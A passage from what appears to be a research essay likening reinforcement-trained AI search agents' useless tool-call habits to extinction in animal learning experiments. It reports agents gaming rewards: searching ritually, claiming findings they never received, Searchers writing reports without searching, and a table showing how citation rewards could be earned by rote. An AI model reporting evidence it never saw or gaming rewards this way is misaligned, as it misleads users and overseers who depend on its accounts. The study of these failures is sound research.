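The format term checks that the agent's tags and tool calls are well formed, and λ sets its weight. Ma and colleagues argue that such training mainly rewards calling tools, but the formula contains no tool bonus, and a correct answer without any search would presumably earn just as much. Under this reward, a search whose results the agent ignores looks more like a habit that training fails to discourage than a way to earn reward.

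Ma and colleagues describe two signs of tool-call hacking. One is that the agent comes to rely on very few of its tools. They took DeepResearcher, an agent that other researchers had trained to search the web and open pages, and retrained it with access to a knowledge graph as well. A knowledge graph stores facts about how people, places and things are related. In a sample of test rollouts, 94.6% of the retrained agent's calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. It also scored lower than the original DeepResearcher on five of seven test sets, as rated by a language model.

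This doesn't show that the agent ignored its search results, because web search may have been enough for most questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent uses a tool more often if it earns reward early in training, and stops trying the others before learning to use them. If so, this resembles the feedback loop Skinner proposed for his pigeons. Repeating the training would help to check, because different runs should settle on different tools if early luck determined the choice, but all on web search if it is the most useful tool.

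The other sign is that changing the retrieved text does not change the agent's reasoning or answer. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" and left the result's structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. Ma and colleagues print one example and say the pattern was consistent across questions, but give no rate.

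### What happens when the search finds nothing

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) report rates from a similar test in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They took 557 questions and a copy of Wikipedia, then removed every passage that could answer the questions. Whenever an agent searched, the tool returned a message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

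One of the agents was Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search with a reward for exactly correct answers. Fewer than 1% of its attempts included a statement that it did not know the answer. The refusals increased its searches per question from 2.9 to 4.6 on one set and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other. In 72% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding that the model had never received, in one case after four refusals in a row.

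The guessing is a reasonable response to Search-R1's reward, which gave no credit for "unknown" but gave credit for a guess that happened to be right. The reward does not explain the invented findings as easily, since the model could have guessed without them. Perhaps the phrase "I found out that" is left over from training, where a search normally returned some text and nothing checked whether the text supported the claim. DeepEyes's claims to see its target in a black image may have a similar origin.

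Two general-purpose Qwen3 models, which had no special training for this test, admitted ignorance in 91% to 100% of cases. They are newer than the model Search-R1 was made from, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Search-R1's training. Rarely admitting ignorance also isn't always a sign of a bad habit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly ever admitted it either, but they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory.

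*EchoSpec* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement, including Search-R1, follow false claims that are repeated in the retrieved text. An agent that carries on as usual when a search fails can therefore still be misled by a plausible page. A test that only blanks out the results would miss this dependence on retrieved text.

On hard questions, an agent's accuracy can depend heavily on what it finds. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examines 366 questions on which some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others were right 2.2% of the time. More searching does not explain the difference, since on questions where only some agents were right, those agents averaged 14 fewer searches than the others.

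### Making the agent cite its evidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, makes the agent declare what it used and then tests the declaration. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples by GPT-5. In these examples, every retrieved item has an identifier, and after each tool call the agent must say whether the results were helpful. If it says they were, it must list the identifiers of the items it relied on. Otherwise it must list none.

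Reinforcement learning then adds three rewards. One of them, the citation reward, is +1 for a step if the declaration is well formed, the verdict agrees with the list, and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. The program averages this reward over the steps that follow a tool call.

The second reward measures whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Let q be the probability that the model outputs "helpful" after seeing the real results, and q' the probability after the program has altered them. If the agent's verdict was "helpful", the program replaces the cited items with text on another topic, and the reward is q − q'. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, while a model that outputs "helpful" regardless of the results gets no reward. If the verdict was "not helpful", the program replaces one item with an invented passage that looks relevant, and the reward is q' − q. In the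 main experiments, the program tests one step per rollout.

The third reward concerns the answer:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

Support is another model's rating of how well the cited evidence backs the answer. Early in training, few answers are correct, so α is high and the agent can earn reward for a well-supported answer even if it is wrong. As average correctness rises, α falls and correctness counts for more. The final reward is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the rollout's overall format is invalid. The citation and evidence rewards keep their full weight throughout training, so the shift toward outcome reward is only partial.

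The finished agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven test sets. Its accuracy, as rated by a language model, averaged 67.4%, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher. On a score based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer, it led by an average of 4.6 points. It also lost less accuracy when Ma and colleagues added a tool unrelated to the task. On a set of biomedical questions, their agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

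Part of the lead may come from the GPT-5 examples. Training on the examples alone gave 45.5% on a set of questions where the finished agent reached 67.2%, but they could still have been a good starting point for reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would start from the same examples and then reward only format and correctness. Higher accuracy also does not show that the answers depend on the evidence. When the search result was just the word "content", the new agent marked it unhelpful and said it would try another tool, but this too is a single example.

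### Whether the citation could become a ritual

The new rewards can themselves encourage useless searches. Suppose the agent already knows the answer to a question late in training, when α is close to zero. The table shows the reward it would receive for each of four ways of responding.

| What the agent does | Citation | Evidence | Answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory without searching | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
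| Searches, always says "not helpful", answers from memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Searches, judges and cites the page, answers from memory | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Searches, judges and cites the page, answers from the page | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |

A search followed by an automatic "not helpful" earns twice as much reward as a direct answer. The citation reward therefore acts as a tool bonus of one third, which gives the agent a reason to search even when it knows the answer.

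The evidence reward reduces the reward for a purely automatic verdict, which is an improvement on checking the format alone. But it measures only the verdict. An agent could read a page just closely enough to see that it is on topic, cite it, then answer from memory, and earn the same reward as if it had used the page. The support rating can't distinguish these cases either if the page and the agent's memory agree.

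Rewarding the agent for changing its verdict when it sees an invented passage also carries some risk. The passage has to look relevant but need not be true, so the reward could teach the agent to trust plausible text, which the agents in *EchoSpec* already do too readily.

An agent's judgment of its search results may be sincere and still not influence what the agent does next. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that tool-using agents rarely stop consulting a source after judging its results useless. In Ma and colleagues' agent, such a ritual would consist of many searches marked "not helpful" and followed by more searches like them.

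A stronger test would alter the cited page and see whether the answer changes, on questions the model cannot answer without tools. Another approach, used in *IG-Search* (2026), rewards each search for the information it returns, measured by comparing the retrieved documents with randomly chosen ones. A page containing nothing new to the model should earn little reward, whatever the model wrote about it. Average accuracy was 43.0% with this comparison and 40.3% when the retrieved documents were compared with no documents, because removing text also changes the length of what the model reads.

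### Rewarding the search first and the answer later

Some developers reward searching only at the start of training. This is close to an experiment that was missing for the image agents, in which developers end a bonus and check whether the habit continues.

Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher in two stages. The first used 350 questions and gave each rollout 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, regardless of the answer. The second used about 8,100 questions and replaced the search reward with one based on the answer. When they left out the first stage with a Llama model, the model skipped searching entirely and answered from memory.

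R1-Searcher kept searching after the bonus ended. A follow-up paper, *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the finished model averaged 2.30 searches per question on four test sets, although one search had been enough to earn the bonus. Much of this searching was probably useful. Song and colleagues had chosen second-stage questions that an untrained model needed at least 10 attempts to get right, even with a search tool. When they replaced the hardest of these with easier ones, the model searched less and its accuracy fell by about two points.

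Some of the searches may have been unnecessary. The agent's successor, R1-Searcher++, averaged 1.61 searches and was rated slightly more accurate, at 55.2% to 52.9%. Song and colleagues conclude that the older agent relied too much on searching. However, they had also trained the new agent to memorize what it retrieved and given it extra reward for searching less, so it may have needed fewer searches.

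A version of R1-Searcher++ without those two features gives a better idea of the early bonus's lasting effect. It learned the format from worked examples instead of a search bonus, and was then trained for correct answers. On two test sets, it made 1.92 and 2.40 searches per question, compared with R1-Searcher's 2.17 and 2.61. Its accuracy, as rated by a language model, was the same on one set and 0.2 points lower on the other. R1-Searcher therefore made only about a quarter of a search more per question. Even that difference may have other causes, because the worked examples also taught the newer agent to answer some steps from memory, and the two agents' answer rewards differed.

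Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, used a different first stage. They gave a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contained a correct answer and 0 if it did not, instead of rewarding the search itself. In the second stage, they rewarded only a correct final answer. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way with the same model trained only on final answers.

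| | Final answers only | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with no search, a repeated query or an invalid search | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Rollouts that retrieved a correct answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Correct final answers | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

The searches became more useful after the reward for them ended. Wang and colleagues describe a change from somewhat exhaustive to more precise searching, but do not report how many searches the agent made. The fall in faulty rollouts does not indicate that number, because a rollout with no search also counts as faulty. The figures also do not show how often the agent answered from the text it retrieved.

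Even this better-aimed reward caused problems when the first stage lasted too long. After about 50 updates, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the share of rollouts that retrieved an answer kept rising. The agent still earned its reward by finding answers but was losing the ability to state them. When the second stage began after this drop, the agent needed much more training to recover.

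### A team that stopped searching

Useful tool use can also disappear, sometimes in more extreme ways than an image agent's loss of zooming. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents that all use the same 4-billion-parameter model. A Leader divides a question into smaller tasks, Searchers look up information and write reports, and an Answerer gives the final answer. In the version they recommend, a teacher model guides the Searchers word by word. For comparison, they trained another version in which the Searchers learned only from whether the final answer was correct, and tested it on the same 1,000 questions throughout training.

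| Training step | Workflows with no search | Workflows that gave an answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the team went from almost always searching to never searching. In a larger final test of 20,000 workflows, each a complete run of the team on a question, it never searched and got 17.8% of the answers right, compared with 28.6% for the same team before any training.

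The Searchers nevertheless kept writing reports, which appeared in more than 99% of the test workflows even though no Searcher had looked anything up. Report writing is arguably the leftover habit, since it continued after the Searchers stopped doing the searches they were supposed to summarize. Someone who checked only whether the team assigned tasks, wrote reports and gave answers would have found nothing wrong.

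Sun and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but their figures suggest that failure to finish contributed. At step 300, half the workflows produced no answer and so got no reward for correctness. In a group where the searching workflows failed to finish, a workflow that skipped the search and guessed correctly would get a positive advantage. Guessing was also more likely to succeed in training than in the tests, because in training the Answerer gave five candidate answers and the team succeeded if any of them was right. The Searchers' rewards were also imprecise, because all the Searchers in a workflow got the same advantage whether or not the Leader used their reports.

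Besides its outcome reward, the Leader could still earn a bonus of up to 0.1 when its Searchers searched. But that bonus affected training only on the Leader's own text, and it did not prevent the collapse.

An outcome reward does not usually make a single search agent stop searching. When Zhao and colleagues applied Search-R1's training method to three models, the agents averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 search turns per question. The same kind of reward can also lead to constant searching. *SAAS* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on outcomes searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory.

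Like the image agent's constant zooming, both extremes are hard to leave because few groups contain both kinds of rollout. Sun and colleagues trained on batches of 32 questions with five workflows each. When 0.5% of workflows skipped the search, each update would have included, on average, slightly less than one group with both kinds, which was enough for the shortcut to spread. After the collapse, none of 20,000 workflows included a search, which suggests a true rate below about 0.015%. At that rate, the agents would try a search less than once in 40 updates. With so few attempts to reinforce, training on correct answers could hardly have restored the searches, even though the agents had answered more questions correctly with them.

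## Extinction in animals and the return of extinguished responses

Once the team of search agents had stopped searching, it was very unlikely to start again. But an animal that stops responding because its reward has ended often starts again, sometimes without getting any reward for it. Researchers who study animals have therefore had to work out how much of the original learning survives extinction, as well as how quickly the response declines.

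### How responding declines

An animal's rewarded response usually declines fairly steadily once the reward stops. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) gave 32 hungry rats five daily half-hour sessions in which pressing a lever earned food pellets, with one available about every 30 seconds. When the pellets stopped, pressing declined over the next four sessions.

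The speed of the decline depends on the reward. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever for direct brain stimulation. Their pressing dropped as soon as the stimulation ended, whereas pressing for food usually declines more gradually. The mice returned to their old rate when pressing produced stimulation again.

A response can take time to extinguish even after only a few rewards. *The Momentum of Compliance* (Nevin, 1996) describes an experiment in which one group of pigeons received food after each of three responses and another group received no food. When neither group could earn food, the first group made about seven times as many responses as the second.

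Sometimes the response increases before it declines. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, call this temporary increase an extinction burst and note that estimates of how often it happens differ widely. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) found bursts in 24% of 113 data sets from the treatment of behavior disorders. Bursts seemed less likely when therapists combined extinction with another procedure.

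The estimates differ partly because a burst can be too short to show up in a session's total. *Menthol facilitates the intravenous self-administration of nicotine in rats* mentions an earlier nicotine experiment in which rats showed a burst only in the first five minutes. But in the paper's own experiment, rats that had licked a spout for nicotine with menthol licked six times as much in the first session without nicotine, and the increase lasted two more sessions. Rats that had received menthol with salt water instead of nicotine showed no burst.

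Experimenters also have to check that an apparent burst is not just how a session normally begins. In *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, people pressed a button in two-minute sessions separated by breaks. Some pressed unusually hard at the start of each session even while still earning rewards. A hard press at the start of extinction would therefore not have been good evidence that they were reacting to losing the reward.

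Nobody has a fully satisfactory explanation of the burst. Frustration may make the animal respond more vigorously, or the animal may simply have more time to respond because it no longer stops to collect and eat its food.

### Why occasional rewards make a response last

Animals usually keep responding longer after rewards stop if only some of their earlier responses were rewarded than if all of them were. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect. In a 1945 experiment, O. H. Mowrer and Helen Jones gave some rats food for every lever press and others food for every fourth press. After the food stopped, the first group pressed the lever about 128 times on average and the second about 272 times.

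Mowrer and Jones suggested that the rats in the second group had learned to press in groups of four. Counted that way, they made only 68 responses in extinction, and their habit was weaker than the first group's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs in runways, where a rat runs only once per trial.

A 1962 experiment by John Theios counts against a simpler idea, that an animal used to unreliable rewards takes longer to notice that they have ended. If each press earns food with a probability of one quarter, ten presses in a row will earn nothing about 6% of the time, so ten failures are only weak evidence that the food has stopped. An animal that has always received food can detect the change after one failure. Theios gave rats a series of trials with food every time between the unreliable training and extinction. This should have made the change easy to notice,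 but the unreliable training still made the rats persist.

Abram Amsel attributed this effect to frustration. A rat that expects food and finds none becomes frustrated, and it soon begins to anticipate frustration as it runs. Because some of these runs still end in food, it learns to keep going when it feels frustrated. A rat that has always found food doesn't experience frustration until extinction, so it has never learned to keep running in spite of it.

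Some evidence supports a role for emotion. According to *Frustrative nonreward*, the tranquilizer chlordiazepoxide eliminated the effect in a runway, as did damage to the hippocampus. But *Affective–associative two-process theory* notes that the theory does not account for partial reinforcement effects found within the same animal when it learns under both kinds of schedule.

E. J. Capaldi's explanation relies only on memory. At the start of each trial, the rat remembers what happened on the last one. If it remembers finding nothing and then finds food, the memory of an unrewarded trial becomes a signal to run. During extinction the rat has this memory on every trial, so it keeps running. A rat that has always found food has never learned to run with such a memory.

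In Capaldi's theory, the order of the trials matters as well as the number of rewards. Suppose two rats each make three runs a day and find food on only one of them. One rat finds it on the last run, when it remembers two failures, and the other finds it on the first run, before any failure that day. The theory predicts that the rat fed on the last run will persist longer, although both receive the same amount of food. The evidence from brain damage does not clearly favor Amsel over Capaldi, because the hippocampus is also important for memory.

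*Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports that rats show this effect under a wide variety of conditions but toads show the reverse. Toads that always found water at the end of a runway learned to approach it faster, and later took longer to stop, than toads that found it only on some trials. Persistence therefore depends on how the animal learns as well as on how unreliable the reward was.

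### Behavioral momentum

John Nevin compared an animal's behavior to a moving object, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to disruption as its mass. An infrequent response can still be persistent, just as a slow, heavy object can be hard to stop.

The usual experiment alternates two settings within a session. For example, a pigeon's key may be lit red for a while and then green, with food more frequent during one color. Once the pecking is stable, the experimenter disrupts it equally in both settings, perhaps by feeding the bird beforehand or by stopping all food. The basic equation, as Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, write it, is

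log(B_x / B_0) = −x / m

Here B_0 is the response rate before the disruption, B_x is the rate during it, x is the strength of the disruption, and m is the behavioral mass. The logarithm is base 10. A larger mass gives a shallower slope when the left-hand side is plotted against x.

In one of Nevin's experiments, pigeons earned 60 rewards an hour in one setting and 20 in the other. He disrupted their pecking by giving them free food in the pauses between settings. The slopes were about −0.10 in the rich setting and −0.15 in the lean one, corresponding to masses of 10 and 6.7. A disruption of strength 3 would reduce pecking to 10^(−0.3), or 50% of its normal rate, in the rich setting and to 10^(−0.45), or 35%, in the lean one. Tripling the reward rate made the mass only one and a half times as large. This is close to what Nevin and Grace found across many experiments, where mass grows roughly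 as the reward rate to the power 0.35.

The more surprising claim is that a reward adds mass to a response even when the animal earns the reward in some other way. Nevin and three colleagues tested this in 1990 with three pigeons and two keys. The table shows how much food the birds could earn under each color and how their pecking on the right-hand key changed.

| Color of the keys | Rewards per hour, right key | Rewards per hour, left key | Pecking on right key before disruption | Resistance to disruption |
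|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 0 | Highest | High |
| Red | 15 | 0 | Slightly lower | Low |
| Green | 15 | 45 | Lowest | High |

Pecking the right key earned the same amount of food under red and green. Under green, the birds could also earn food by pecking the left key, so they pecked the right key less. But this extra food also made their right-key pecking more persistent. When all food stopped, the birds at first pecked the right key more under red, but later pecked it more under green. The same pattern appeared in all three birds, whether the experimenters stopped the food, fed the birds before the session or let them eat their fill during it.

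In a companion experiment, adding food in one setting regardless of pecking also lowered the rate of pecking there but made it more resistant to disruption. Nevin concluded that the rate of a response depends on how the response is related to reward, while its persistence depends on how much reward the setting signals. Persistence also depends on the rewards available in other settings. When Nevin kept one setting at 60 rewards an hour, pecking there was less persistent if the other setting provided 300 rewards an hour than if it provided 10.

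Other experimenters found the same effect of free rewards in rats pressing levers, in adults with intellectual disabilities sorting objects while a television was on, and in college students who had a puzzle book to distract them from typing. This suggests that the effect does not depend on pigeons' tendency to peck at any light that signals food.

The partial reinforcement effect is a serious problem for the basic equation. An animal that receives food for every response gets more food than one that receives it occasionally, so its responding should last longer in extinction, yet it usually ends sooner. Nevin and Grace's solution is that stopping very frequent food also changes the animal's surroundings more. They extend the equation to

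log(B_x / B_0) = −x(c + d·r) / r^a

In this version, x is the time in extinction and r is the earlier reward rate. The effect of ending the link between response and reward is c, the effect of the change in surroundings is d, and the mass is r^a. With the values Nevin and Grace estimated (c = 1, d = 0.001 and a = 0.35), the slope is −0.25 after training with 60 rewards an hour, −0.17 after 500, and −0.27 after 4,000. So responding becomes more persistent as rewards become more frequent, but only up to a point. The extension shows how the two findings could fit together, but it is not a strong test, because Nevin and Grace estimated four numbers from only nine slopes. Their equation also can't produce an extinction burst, because it only allows responding to decline.

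Other failures of momentum theory are harder to fix. When animals worked under a single schedule for many sessions, instead of alternating between two within a session, richer reward did not reliably make them more persistent. Pigeons that had to peck slowly to earn food resisted disruption more than pigeons that had to peck quickly, even though both groups earned food equally often. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, reward size did not affect people's persistence in either of two experiments. Momentum is therefore best treated as a set of regularities found mainly when an animal moves between richer and leaner settings.

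### Four ways a response comes back

An older view was that extinction reverses the original learning. The Rescorla-Wagner model, developed in the 1970s, makes this precise. If V is the strength of an association, each trial changes it by

ΔV = k(λ − V)

where k is the learning rate and λ is 1 on a trial with reward and 0 on a trial without. Suppose V has reached 1 and k is 0.3. Each unrewarded trial then removes 30% of what is left, and after ten such trials V is about 0.03. The model keeps no record that V was ever higher, so an animal that had been through extinction would be almost the same as one that had never been trained.

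According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong. Mark Bouton, who led the rat experiments above, instead proposes that the animal learns something new during extinction, and that this new memory competes with the old one. Four kinds of experiment support his view.

The simplest way to bring back an extinguished response is to wait. Its return after some time away from extinction is called spontaneous recovery. In *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, experimenters extinguished a learned fear in aging mice and later began a second round of extinction. The mice showed more fear at the start of the second round than at the end of the first, whether or not they had received a reminder in between.

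Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. Bouton and colleagues used two sets of boxes with different smells, floors and wall patterns. Half the rats learned to press the lever in box A, went through extinction in box B, and were then tested in both. They pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B. The other half went through both training and extinction in A, and pressed 67.2% more in B than in A. All 32 rats pressed more in the box where extinction had not taken place.

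The smaller effect is more informative. A rat might press more on returning to A because it associates that box with food. The second group had no such reason to press more in B, where pressing had never earned food. Moving to a new box after training had even reduced the first group's pressing somewhat during extinction. The second group still pressed more in B, so the extinction they had learned in A must not have carried over completely.

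More extinction did not prevent renewal. Bouton and colleagues gave some rats 12 extinction sessions instead of four, all in the training box. These rats pressed less in both boxes, but moving to the other box increased their pressing at least as reliably as it did after four sessions. Renewal does not always occur in a new place, however. Several earlier teams had failed to find it, and in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats that had learned to check a port for a drink checked it less in a new place than in the place where extinction had occurred.

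Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal receives the original reward or punishment regardless of what it does. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the basic fear experiment. Animals learn that a signal predicts a shock, and then the signal occurs without shocks until their fear declines. One group then receives shocks without the signal. When the signal returns, this group fears it more than the other animals do, especially if the extra shocks happened in the same place as the test.

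Free food can revive lever pressing in a similar way. The first feeding after Skinner's side-hopping pigeon had slowed down may have acted partly as a reminder, as well as a new accidental reward. A signal that used to accompany food can also have some effect. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, rats had pressed a lever for pellets and a flash of light. After six sessions with neither, they saw one free flash, and then each press produced the light but no food. Their pressing increased, but this can't be attributed to the free flash alone because their presses were also earning the light.

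Resurgence is the return of an old response when a newer one is no longer rewarded. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment with rats that had seven levers in a row. The rats first earned food by pressing the middle lever, and they occasionally pressed the others, less often the farther a lever was from the middle. The experimenters then gave food only for pulling a chain. When chain pulling stopped earning food too, the rats temporarily went back to pressing the levers. Their presses were spread across the row much as they had been in the original training, so the rats were not just responding at random.

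Resurgence matters in treatment because therapists often replace a harmful behavior with a harmless one that earns the same reward, and the harmless behavior may later stop earning it. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) report in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* that alternating sessions with and without reward for the replacement behavior can reduce resurgence. In the sessions without reward, the animal experiences the replacement failing while the old response also earns nothing.

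These effects may not share a single mechanism. In studies of fear, damage to the hippocampus could abolish renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibers connected to the hippocampus, could abolish reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery. The effects also do not show that all of the original learning survives. A response that returns is often weaker than before or soon declines again, so extinction could erase part of the original learning and suppress the rest.

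### Testing whether an act is a habit

Many psychologists use "habit" for an act that a situation triggers whether or not the animal currently wants what the act produces. This is narrower than the everyday sense of anything one does regularly. An animal performs a goal-directed act, by contrast, because it expects a particular result and wants it. A rat's lever press looks the same whether it is habitual or goal-directed.

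In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced a way to tell goal-directed actions from habits. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made the rats dislike one kind by following it with an injection that made them ill. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, without receiving any pellets, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free ones.

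Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one food, so only the connection between pressing and a particular pellet can explain the difference. Withholding the pellets during the test was essential, because otherwise even rats that started out pressing from habit could have learned to stop by tasting the disliked food.

Adams reported the next year that this sensitivity could disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less when they no longer liked the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. By the definition above, pressing had become a habit for the second group.

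The other test breaks the contingency between the act and its result. An experimenter can give the reward just as often when the animal does nothing, or can reverse the relation so that responding prevents the reward, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. An animal acting on its knowledge of consequences should stop responding, whereas a habit should be slow to change.

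The devaluation test shows whether the act depends on how much the animal wants the result, and the contingency test shows whether it depends on the act's effect on that result. Neither test measures resistance to extinction, since a rat may press for a pellet it no longer likes and still stop after enough presses that produce nothing.

Long practice does not always produce a habit in rats. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol and received it after every third press on average. They pressed less when they had just had access to alcohol than when they had just had access to sugar water. This held after at least 100 sessions, though some rats had become less sensitive to the earlier access and others more. The schedule may partly explain this. When rewards depend on the number of presses, pressing faster earns more of them,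 so the animal has constant evidence that its actions produce the rewards.

Producing habits in people by overtraining has been harder still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, although simple overtraining had worked in many experiments with rats. Molinero and colleagues found that the contingency test did not detect habits in people either. These failures don't show that people have no habits, because a laboratory task provides a few hours of practice at most, and participants who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention to the consequences than they do at home.

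Positive results also need care. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an experimenter may fail to make the reward unattractive enough. A person or animal that still wants it a little has a good reason to keep responding, and the experimenter will mistake a goal-directed act for a habit. Experimenters therefore need to measure whether the subject still wants the reward before concluding anything from persistence.

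### Four ways to remove a response

The table compares four of the ways an experimenter can try to stop an animal's behavior by changing what follows it.

| Procedure | What happens if the animal keeps responding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reward | Nothing | The response may increase at first and can return later |
| Give the reward regardless of the act | The reward arrives as often as before | The free reward can make the response more persistent |
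| Reward the absence of the act | The reward comes later or not at all | It may fail if the setting itself triggers the act |
| Impose a cost on the act | The animal receives the reward and a punishment | The response can resume when the cost ends |

Another way to weaken a response is to give the animal the reward whether or not it responds, so that it has no reason to respond but loses nothing. Nevin and Grace note that responding generally declines. Because food keeps arriving, the animal's surroundings change less than in ordinary extinction, which may also make a burst of responding less likely. But the momentum experiments suggest that free food in a setting makes any response there harder to disrupt by other means. The decline can also be very slow, as it was for the trained pigeons that kept pecking a lighted key when their food no longer depended on it.

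An omission schedule goes further by rewarding the animal for not responding, so that each response delays or forfeits a reward. The mice that had pressed for brain stimulation later received it every 10 seconds if they did not press, while each press delayed it by 15 seconds. Pressing fell quickly in all of them over three sessions.

Comparing an animal with a partner, as in the experiments on rats' drinking, can show how much the omission rule adds to the effect of free reward. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, each lever press delayed one rat's next pellet by a minute, while its partner's presses had no effect. If the first rat stops pressing sooner than its partner, it must have learned that pressing delays food, and not merely that food comes without pressing.

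Omission can fail when a signal for food naturally triggers the response. Pigeons will peck a lighted key that signals food even if every peck cancels that food. They lose rewards by pecking, but food still follows the light when they refrain, so the light remains a signal for food and keeps making them peck.

To reduce an unwanted behavior, therapists often reward a different one. Nevin and Grace describe a child with an intellectual disability who stole food. Rewarding the child for eating properly made the thefts much less frequent. But when the therapists physically blocked the remaining thefts, the child kept trying to steal for far longer than in an earlier period without the extra rewards. The rewards for good behavior had apparently made stealing both rarer and more persistent, just as food for the left key did to pecks on the right one. This is a single case and no reason for therapists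 to avoid such rewards, but it does mean that the frequency of a behavior during treatment is a poor guide to how easily it will disappear afterward.

Punishment, such as a mild electric shock, can suppress a response that still earns food. In one experiment, pigeons received occasional shocks for pecking in two settings. The shocks came at the same rate in both, but the pigeons reduced their pecking less in the setting with more food. A punishment that is sufficient in one setting may therefore be too weak in another. Punishment also gives the animal no evidence that the reward has ended, so if the shocks stop and pecking still produces food, the pigeon has good reason to start pecking again.

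## Detecting and removing leftover tool-use habits

The animal experiments are more useful for testing an agent than for predicting what happens when its reward stops. A deployed agent's parameters stay fixed, so a useless habit can continue at the same rate through a million searches, and it should not show spontaneous recovery after a rest. If the rate changes from one week to the next, the questions, instructions or tools must have changed.

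Retraining also differs from extinction, which only requires an animal to make the response and get no reward. GRPO learns by comparing rollouts, so it needs some with the call and some without. If every rollout contains exactly one useless search, even a heavy penalty for searching has no effect. Taking the tool away during retraining doesn't provide that comparison, and Qwen3-VL's zooming habit persisted after such training.

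### Retraining in one setting

Renewal, the return of an extinguished response in different surroundings, is the finding from animal research most likely to matter for agents. An agent's surroundings are the text and images it receives, including its instructions and tool descriptions. Retraining changes parameters that the agent uses everywhere, so the effect can spread to other settings, but the rewards apply only in the settings used for retraining.

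The animal experiments suggest that a tool habit removed in one setting would return in another, but this is a conjecture. Agents may also show a counterpart of resurgence, with an old call returning when a newer tool stops working, but this is a conjecture too. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an uninformative tag triggered needless searches. This supports only the premise that a setting can control a habit, because they did not try to train the searching away.

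OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that depended partly on its setting. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favor answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as ChatGPT did otherwise. During training, the words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by almost the same proportion. A test without those instructions would therefore have detected the habit but greatly underestimated how common it was with them.

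When employees noticed GPT-5.5 using the same creature words in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction against them. It also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the agent to use those words. An instruction can suppress a habit without removing it, so testers should also run the agent without the instruction.

### Testing an invented agent

Suppose a company has an agent that answers employees' questions about travel expenses and can search the company's rulebook. Early in training, the developers gave the agent extra reward for searching, then later removed it. The agent still searches before nearly every answer, even when someone asks for the cost of 14 nights at $120.

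The developers collect 300 arithmetic questions and 100 questions about rules, all of which led the agent to search. They can return the agent to its exact state before a search result arrived and let it continue several times, which experimenters can't do with animals. The table gives invented results for two tests.

| Number of questions on which... | Arithmetic (300) | Rules (100) |
|---|---|---|
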